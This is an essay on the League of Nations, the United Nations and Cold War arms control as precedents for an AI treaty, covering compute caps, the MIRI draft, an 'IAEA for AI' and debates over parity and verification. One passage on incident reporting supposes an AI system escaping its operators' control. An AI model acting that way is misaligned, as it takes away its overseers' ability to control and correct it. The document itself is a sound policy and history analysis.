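# The League of Nations, the United Nations and nuclear arms control as precedents for an AI treaty

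## The institutions and treaties, and what an AI treaty would be

An AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states that limits how governments and companies develop or use the most capable AI systems. The leading AI powers have no such agreement, so both supporters and opponents of one draw largely on older attempts to restrain war and dangerous technology: the League of Nations, the United Nations, and a long series of agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The League collapsed within a generation. The United Nations has lasted more than eighty years, though it has not stopped its strongest members from going to war. Some of the nuclear treaties limited arsenals for decades and then lapsed.

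The nuclear comparison is by far the most common. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies build and that outsiders find hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is fair, but it also means a precedent can supply an idea for a treaty without being evidence that the treaty would work.

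### Terms

Arms control means agreed limits on the possession, testing, deployment or use of weapons. It includes disarmament but does not require it. New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, still allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads.

Collective security is an arrangement in which all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. It differs from an alliance, which is usually directed against an outside enemy. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, other League members imposed economic sanctions on Italy, a fellow member. Collective security is difficult when the attacker is a great power, a state so strong that no international body can coerce it without risking a major war.

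Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. A state can do some of this without permission by watching another state with its own satellites and remote sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Other kinds of verification require access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, cameras and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons. Defense News' *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024) describes software that watches the agency's video feeds and alerts a human reviewer if a cask of radioactive material unexpectedly leaves its place. How much evidence is enough remains a political judgment. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while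 the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

Strategic parity is a rough equality of overall military strength, so that neither rival expects to win by continuing the arms race. By 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting long-range missiles, each could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. The Soviet Union had more missile launchers, but the United States had more warheads and more long-range bombers.

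A government usually becomes bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, normally after approval at home, rather than when it signs. Many treaties take effect only once enough states have ratified. The only multilateral AI convention now open for signature is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe describes it as the first international treaty meant to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe member states, and by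 September 2026 it was still not in force.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls this "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which summarises his analysis in Hungarian. It has the form of a treaty, but so far it has mostly served to signal support. Signing has some legal weight, since the general law of treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Still, governments have received credit for signing without taking on the full obligations.

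### The timeline

Treaty dates refer to when states signed the treaty or when it opened for signature. Several treaties came into force years later, including the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

| Date | Institution or treaty | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 to 1946 | League of Nations | The first standing organisation of states for preventing war; its members wound it up after the Second World War |
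| 1945 | United Nations | The League's successor; five permanent members of its Security Council each hold a veto, the power to block a substantive decision |
| 1946 | UN Atomic Energy Commission | Debated international control of atomic energy, reached deadlock and stopped work in 1949 |
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Promotes civilian nuclear energy and runs safeguards against its diversion to weapons |
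| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Recognises five nuclear-weapon states; all other parties renounce the weapons and keep access to civilian nuclear technology |
| 1972 | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Froze American and Soviet ballistic missile launchers for five years and restricted missile defences; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
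| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons; has no inspectorate |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | Cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, with extensive inspections; expired in 2009 |
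| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction, under a permanent inspectorate in The Hague |
| 2010 | New START | Capped American and Russian deployed long-range warheads; expired in February 2026 |

These entries differ in scope. The League and the United Nations were meant to prevent war in general, including wars no one had foreseen. The treaties below them mostly covered one class of weapon, or one activity such as testing, and several had only two parties. A failure of the League is therefore weak evidence against a narrow treaty on AI chips, and the success of a missile treaty between two countries is weak evidence that a body meant to govern everyone would work.

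The precedents also differ in timing. SALT I, the INF Treaty and both START treaties limited weapons that the two sides already had in large numbers and understood well. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, which ended in failure, began work when only the United States had the bomb. It is the closest of these precedents to the position some AI treaty advocates describe, in which states would agree on limits before anyone has built the most dangerous systems.

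The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapon, but only the chemical convention came with inspectors. Their organisation has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, according to Defense News. The biological convention lacks inspectors partly because biotechnology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. *Proving the Negative* gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Political disputes, including those over commercial confidentiality and export controls, also contributed.

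### Four things called an AI treaty

The phrase "AI treaty" covers at least four proposals, and a precedent that supports one of them may be irrelevant to another.

The most ambitious kind of AI treaty would halt or cap the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most drafts would do this by controlling compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, matches each of its articles with earlier practice. Its numerical thresholds are best guesses, and it leaves much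 of the detail to annexes, as the NPT left the details of inspection to later agreements.

The historical case for a cap requires evidence that great powers will give up a capability while they are still competing for it. SALT I offers only partial support, because it froze forces that could already destroy both countries. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a treaty, cites the NPT, the bans on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases as evidence that states have done similar things to some extent. These examples support little more than that limited claim, and the speaker warns the audience against treating the proposal as normal.

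A non-proliferation bargain places fewer limits on the leading states than on everyone else. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept access to civilian nuclear power, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament but accepted no numerical limit on their arsenals. Hatz describes an AI version, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI broadly and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to states outside the arrangement. Advanced chips would be controlled as uranium and plutonium are in the nuclear system.

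Such a club would divide the world into those who have the technology and those who rent it, a complaint long made about the NPT. The leading powers would also have to agree with one another first. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. The historical question for this kind of treaty is therefore whether the United States and China could jointly guard a technology while still competing in it.

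Other proposals limit particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The usual example is a state's promise that no AI system will ever decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found this scenario fairly easy to disavow but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The United States voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems, although the text only encouraged states to explore the risks together, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. After the November 2026 Trump–Xi meeting, the US Treasury secretary described an understanding on human control of military decisions, but it appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders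 agree on human control of military SI*.

States have spent longer discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed in 2026 that states start negotiating rules. Countries at the Geneva conference that November instead agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The older parallel is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep their stocks. A limit on use leaves the capability in place, so the limit's value depends on whether governments keep their promises under the pressure of war.

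The last proposal is a duty to report incidents, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control or causing a military false alarm. A direct precedent is the 1986 convention, signed after the Chernobyl disaster, that requires states to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border. A reporting duty is a borderline case of an AI treaty, because a state could comply fully and still build any AI system it wanted.

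A confidence-building measure is the voluntary form of the same idea. It is a step, such as a hotline or advance notification, that reduces the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the US–China incident channel agreed in September 2026 as one because it has no enforcement or verification and restrains neither side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants talks to go further and lead to limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on America's. The Brookings article objects that this treats a conversation about reducing risk as if it were an arms control negotiation.

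*Proving the Negative* examines an agreement that goes further than reporting but stops short of a cap. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute in advance and allow it to be monitored. Development would continue, but with fewer surprises. Even this agreement needs a good deal of verification, so a treaty that limits little may not be easy to check.

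Each proposal would also need a different kind of institution. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, identifies seven models, including bodies that enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies or distribute benefits. A cap would depend mainly on enforcement. A non-proliferation bargain would need both enforcement and distribution, which is roughly the IAEA's double role. The review also urges caution in borrowing from organisations founded decades ago, because states now tend to extend existing rules and bodies, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

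### The present position and the dispute over precedent

As of December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits frontier AI development in the United States and China, despite talks between the two governments this year. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Robert Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of development, in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay dated 3 December.

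Interpretations of the history differ on whether that could change soon. Advocates of a binding treaty think one is achievable because hostile states have reached agreements before when they faced a common danger. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* makes this argument. So does the campaign AI Red Lines, which asked governments for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate.

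Sceptics hold that rivals agree to serious limits only as equals, or after one of them has lost. On this view, the Cold War treaties depended on parity, and the leader in a race has little reason to stop if winning might bring a lasting monopoly. Others would start more modestly, with hotlines, notifications and shared technical standards, and leave binding limits until there is some trust. Trager's proposal for an international body to set AI standards is one of these more modest proposals.

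The three camps disagree partly about what happened, including whether the League failed because of its rules or because its strongest members would not act, and what the United Nations changed. They also dispute whether a frightening crisis makes governments cooperate or only talk, and whether the plan to internationalise atomic energy ever had a chance. Sceptics suspect that arms control treaties mostly record what states had already decided to do, while advocates think the treaties really restrained them. All three camps need to know whether a government could verify that the chips in a foreign data centre were doing only what a treaty allowed, without exposing its own secrets or demanding all of its rival's.

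## The case that a binding AI treaty is within reach

People who think a binding treaty is achievable argue that hostile states have limited weapons that each side thought vital, that shared fear of a catastrophe can outweigh rivalry, and that advanced AI depends on scarce equipment that governments can count and control. They conclude that rivals could agree on limits and check each other's compliance. Diplomats and campaigners mostly argue from history and shared fear, while the researchers who have drafted treaties put more weight on the equipment.

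### The argument step by step

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the chemical weapons inspectorate, write that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy cites two recent agreements, a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation, as evidence that states still cooperate in a divided world. Neither agreement required a great power to give up military strength, so they are weak evidence that states would accept a limit on frontier AI.

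Older arms treaties are better evidence, because they show that rivals have accepted cuts in weapons they valued, though not always for long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites START I, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than four thousand warheads, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. These were the largest warships of the day and the main measure of naval strength, and the signatories had been competing to build them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the limits ended two years later.

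The claim about fear is partly about self-interest. If an AI system that no one could control would kill everyone, the country that built it first would gain nothing. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate who signed the AI Red Lines appeal, said that "cooperation is the only rational way to pursue national interests" when threats are irreversible and borderless. CoinGeek reported that Üzümcü called preventing such harm a "vital common interest". Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a global halt.

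This works only if governments share the fear, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, notes that the bombs dropped in the Second World War made the nuclear danger obvious, while experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI would cause a catastrophe. Advocates reply that political will can appear suddenly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short version of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, observes that this has happened with many policies. Andrea Miotti, a campaigner for a ban, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

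In November 2024 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed that no one should delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. The agreement is a small sign of shared fear, and The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) treats it as a precedent for wider cooperation. But neither government was known to want to delegate those decisions, so neither gave up much by agreeing.

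Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, according to Scher and colleagues. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print those processors. The Korea Times puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. On those figures, a treaty between the United States and China would cover about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity.

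Two trends weaken this. China is building its own chip industry, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year, so although chips remain scarce, a developer needs fewer of them to reach the same level.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even very soon, if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Most of the less intrusive methods still need years of research. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. A treaty signed now would therefore need intrusive inspections.

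### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their draft has fifteen articles. Its central rule forbids parties to build artificial superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No one knows which training run would produce such a system, so the draft limits the size of every run, measured in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs.

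| Subject | What states must do | Older provision that the draft follows |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Allow no run above 10²⁴ operations; report runs above 10²² and get approval for them | The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty's cap of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests |
| Existing chips | Within 120 days, put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared, monitored site | START I's exchange of weapon locations and its on-site inspections |
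| New chips | Let monitors track chips from the factory to the data centre | The INF Treaty's monitoring of traffic at the gates of former missile factories |
| Research | Prohibit or monitor work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons data secret by default |
| Suspected cheating | Give inspectors access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country | The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections |
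| Withdrawal | Give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable large chip clusters | The Outer Space Treaty's one-year notice; the duty to surrender equipment goes beyond known precedents |

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in roughly a week at half their top speed, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the level that requires approval, but would find it impractical to reach the prohibited one.

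The limits in the MIRI draft are severe. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The draft would let people keep using those models but not train them much further, because it limits additional training of existing systems to 10²³ operations. The START and naval treaties also set limits below what the parties already had, but they left each country with a large force, whereas the MIRI draft would stop the whole field from advancing.

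A new Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring, and the United States and China would check its work with their own intelligence services. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so each government could stop medium-sized training projects in the other's territory. An Executive Council would oversee the technical body. It would at first have only the United States and China as members, and it could act only by consensus.

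The draft's annotations compare this council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and can decide by vote. The difference matters most for challenge inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft instead requires every council member to approve, so China could block an inspection of a suspicious Chinese facility and the United States could block one in Nevada. A formal finding that either country had broken the agreement would also need that country's consent. To detect violations by either country, the draft relies on routine monitoring at declared sites, spying, and whistleblowers, whom it would protect and offer asylum.

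Under the draft, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The council can then order more monitoring, demand the surrender of chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a party may sabotage or bomb facilities that are working towards superintelligence, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

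Scher and colleagues find precedents for this in Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But Chapter VII gives the power to use force to the Security Council, and the targets in the military examples were all much weaker than the attackers. Those examples offer little guidance on what Washington could safely do about a secret training run in China.

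Research may be the hardest part to control. The draft needs research limits because better algorithms would otherwise let developers do more with the permitted computation. Its verification plan includes interviews with researchers and checks on where they work, which is plausible while only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) develops this part of the plan but leaves open which research should be prohibited.

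AI systems that do research themselves would weaken the plan. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 could not speed up AI development much, so their draft let people keep running them under supervision. They add that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI development, a treaty would have to control how people use it as well as how they train it. By September 2026, Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* was describing AI progress as accelerated by recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A draft written today would probably need more intrusive rules than the 2025 text.

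### A pause built into the hardware

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". It has the same aim as the MIRI draft but relies more on controls built into the chips. Some chips would have a fixed computing ceiling, and others would stop working unless an authority renewed their licence. States would keep a global registry of chips, limit production and exports, and require sellers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. An expert panel would lower the computing threshold as algorithms improved.

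The proposal draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, with their inspectorates, and on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar is not a treaty and has no inspectors. The penalties that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, such as fines for data centres and the seizure of illicit chips, are ones that a national regulator would impose on a company, and they would not settle what happens when the government itself is cheating. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume that the political will or the technology is ready.

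### An "IAEA for AI"

The proposal with the most political support, an AI organisation similar to the IAEA, is also the least specific. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea in 2023. The Elders, a group of former leaders, called for an international AI safety body that May, and Robinson later repeated the call in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*. Wasil writes that most versions would set safety standards, monitor whether developers follow them and spread the benefits of AI around the world. Some would also track advanced chips.

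A few plans connect the agency to binding duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one by Haydn Belfield that would pair an international AI agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the NPT. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes another, from 2025, in which the United States and China would start talks immediately and the UN would have an agency running by 2028.

In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and governments to share reports of serious incidents (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre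 compared this institution to the IAEA (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

Twenty-two leaders had signed the appeal by the day of its launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. None came from the five permanent members of the Security Council. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

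Even the appeal's sponsors have left the agency's form open. Stubb would prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but does not want anyone to reject the idea merely because of the UN connection, and Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take it up, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The appeal does not include a request to slow AI research. It is evidence of wide support for an agency, but much weaker evidence of support for the kind of limit MIRI wants.

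The IAEA began work eleven years before the NPT opened for signature. Until that treaty took effect, inspectors could generally check only the materials and facilities that particular governments had agreed to put under safeguards. An AI agency without a treaty would be similarly limited. It could publish standards and build expertise, which might help later negotiators, but it would have few obligations to verify.

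The IAEA also cannot punish violators. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the response depends on the great powers. Wasil recounts how sanctions on Iran led to a 2015 deal that restricted its nuclear programme and expanded inspections, and how the United States left that deal in 2018. The chemical weapons inspectorate has the same weakness. Its member states suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria prevented stronger action in the Security Council.

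*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the IAEA works because inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, whereas AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to measure. Treaty drafters answer that inspectors could count chips and operations instead. That would work as long as computing power remains a reasonable guide to capability. But if the threefold yearly gain in efficiency continued, a run of 10²⁴ operations in two years' time would achieve what takes nine times as many operations today.

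### Are treaties too slow?

Many sceptics who accept all of this still doubt that diplomats could finish in time. The record of major agreements is mixed.

| Agreement | Negotiations | Approximate length | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 to February 1922 | 3 months | 1923 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1955 to August 1963 | 8 years | 1963 |
| SALT I | November 1969 to May 1972 | 2½ years | 1972 |
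| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 to 1992 | 12 years | 1997 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 to December 1987 | 6 years | 1988 |
| START I | 1982 to 1991 | 9 years | 1994 |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | July to September 1986 | 2 months | 1986 |
| New START | April 2009 to April 2010 | 1 year | 2011 |

In some long arms control negotiations, political deadlock seems to have taken more time than drafting, which supports the optimists' case. After eight years of intermittent talks on a test ban, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the final text in Moscow in under two weeks, because they had stopped trying to include underground tests. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) in 1983, and negotiations did not resume until 1985. In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on these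 missiles also cover American missile defences, and the two sides signed a treaty within ten months.

The quickest agreements also had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. New START's negotiators could adapt definitions and inspection rules that both countries had used for fifteen years under START I. The 1986 convention followed the Chernobyl disaster, but its drafters also had voluntary IAEA guidelines from the year before. They were asking governments to share information rather than give anything up.

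The Washington Naval Treaty is the best precedent for a quick agreement, because it imposed deep cuts on great powers after only three months of talks. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference with a detailed plan for which ships to scrap. But battleships were large, few and hard to hide, and the treaty needed no inspectors. A cap on AI training would need inspections inside commercial facilities, and these were one of the hardest issues in the chemical weapons talks. START I took nine years to negotiate even though it had only two parties, as MIRI's proposed opening agreement would.

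Optimists have proposed ways to shorten the process. Scher and colleagues want a treaty text ready before leaders decide they need one, and suggest that the United States and China start by exchanging information and testing inspection methods together. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes that states quickly adopt a general agreement on aims and procedures, then add separate protocols on urgent problems. This saves time mainly by postponing the hardest commitments. States used this method successfully for the ozone layer, adopting a framework convention in 1985 and binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. For climate change, they adopted a framework convention in 1992 and binding targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified.

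A former OECD chief of staff argues in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments can create institutions quickly when they want to, citing the International Energy Agency, which followed the 1970s oil shocks, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. Both are fair examples, but their founders were mostly allies, and none had to let a military rival inspect a strategic industry.

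Because AI advances quickly, a workable treaty would also have to let someone change its numerical limits without a new round of ratification. Suppose negotiators fixed a training limit on the first day of talks and the threefold yearly gain in efficiency continued. After talks as long as SALT I's, developers could stay within the limit and train systems that would have required about 16 times as much computation when the talks began. After six years, the length of the INF talks, the factor would be more than 700. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body tighten thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

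That would help only after the treaty was in force. Common Dreams reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that the danger could increase dramatically as soon as 2027 or 2028. If talks opened in January 2027 and took as long as SALT I, they would end in mid-2029. If they took as long as New START, they would end in early 2028, and ratification could take most of another year.

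## The case that rivals sign only as equals or after one has lost

A fast negotiation is useful only if both governments want to sign. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia, thinks that under present conditions they won't both want to. He argues this mostly from the Cold War in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on 24 September 2026, the day Xi Jinping met President Trump at the White House.

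### McGuire's argument

McGuire estimates that American AI companies are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. That is a clear lead, but small enough for China to believe it can overtake them. Both governments consider leadership in AI vital to their security, so each wants to reduce the dangers of AI only if it can do so without losing the lead or the hope of gaining it. They therefore have little to agree on, since a treaty that froze both countries where they stand would keep China in second place, while one that let China catch up would end the American advantage.

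McGuire writes that every past bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either when the two countries were already at overall strategic parity or after one of them had concluded that it could not win and had better accept a disadvantage. He finds no case in which two unequal states regulated a critical technology and the leader gave up its overall advantage, or in which the agreement held back the weaker state before that state had given up the race. He concludes that a US–China deal on AI development today would be "without precedent in the history of arms control".

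He thinks a deal is possible and expects both countries to need one eventually. He advises Washington to first convince China that it cannot catch up.

### The Cold War treaties

McGuire's cases cover most of the major treaties between Washington and Moscow.

| Treaty | Main limits | Why McGuire thinks it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963, and Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water; no underground tests above 150 kilotons | Same limits for both, after each had tested extensively |
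| SALT I, 1972 | Five-year freeze on missile launchers: about 1,600 Soviet and 1,054 American on land, and up to 950 Soviet and 710 American on submarines | The American lead in warheads balanced the Soviet lead in missiles |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, with 100 interceptors per site; one site each after a 1974 protocol | Same limits for both; the United States had better technology, the Soviet Union had deployed more |
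| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250; never ratified | Same limits for both |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The Soviet Union had decided that it could not afford the race |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | Same limits for both |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads each | Same limits for both |

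SALT I was roughly balanced even though it let the Soviet Union keep more missiles than the United States. It did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and the United States had already begun to fit its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. This advantage lasted only a few years, because the treaty left the Soviet Union free to copy it. The Soviet Union first tested a missile of this kind in 1973, and because its missiles were larger, they could eventually carry more warheads.

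In the ABM Treaty, the United States accepted limits on a technology in which it was ahead. According to McGuire, American officials did not expect their lead to be worth much, because they thought the Soviet Union could always overwhelm a missile defence by building more missiles, which were cheap by comparison. This precedent would apply to AI only if an American government reached a similar judgment about its lead in AI, and at the moment the government believes the opposite.

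The INF Treaty is McGuire's main example of a state signing because it was losing. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, while the United States eliminated 846 and 283. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was ahead. McGuire writes that Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded by 1987 that his country could not afford to keep competing, particularly as American missile defence and precision weapons improved.

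The timing fits this account less well. Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on American missile defences shortly after the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued in Moscow that such defences would be easy to defeat, so he may have given way partly because the American lead worried him less. In return for his own missiles, he also got a treaty that removed American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, where they were minutes from Soviet targets.

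The 1963 test ban fits McGuire's rule worst. The United States then had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders had not given up, since they spent the next decade catching up. Both countries could sign because the treaty still allowed underground tests and so did little to slow either weapons programme. The rule survives if it covers only treaties that seriously hold back the weaker side, but then unequal rivals can still agree on quite a lot, provided that neither has to stop its programme.

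### What counts as parity

McGuire does not say how to measure parity before a negotiation begins. For SALT I he compares Soviet missiles with American warheads, and for the ABM Treaty he compares American technology with Soviet deployments and cheap missiles. Those judgments are reasonable, and American officials made similar ones at the time. But the claim becomes partly true by definition, because a historian with enough kinds of strength to choose from could describe almost any treaty two governments signed willingly as balanced, and explain the rest by saying that the loser had given up.

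A measure that does not depend on the treaty would avoid this. Each superpower's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack would qualify, but it shows only that both were vulnerable, which two countries can be without being equal. Similarly, the United States and Russia were equal in nuclear weapons but little else when they signed New START in 2010. The American economy was about ten times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces were far stronger.

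The sample is also small, with about eight treaties, all between the same two rivals. Several other things changed at about the same time as the military balance. For example, reconnaissance satellites began to show each side what the other had built. In an earlier article, McGuire himself gives an explanation that does not require parity. He says that nuclear talks produced nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the test ban and the Moscow–Washington hotline followed within nine months.

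Older bilateral agreements give the rule some independent support. In 1902 Argentina and Chile ended an expensive naval race by giving up warships under construction and agreeing to keep their fleets roughly equal. In 1935 Britain and Germany agreed that the German surface fleet could grow to 35 percent of British tonnage. This limit was unequal, and Germany did not intend to stay behind, but Germany was years away from reaching it, and Hitler renounced the agreement in 1939. The agreement restrained Germany so little that McGuire could fairly exclude it.

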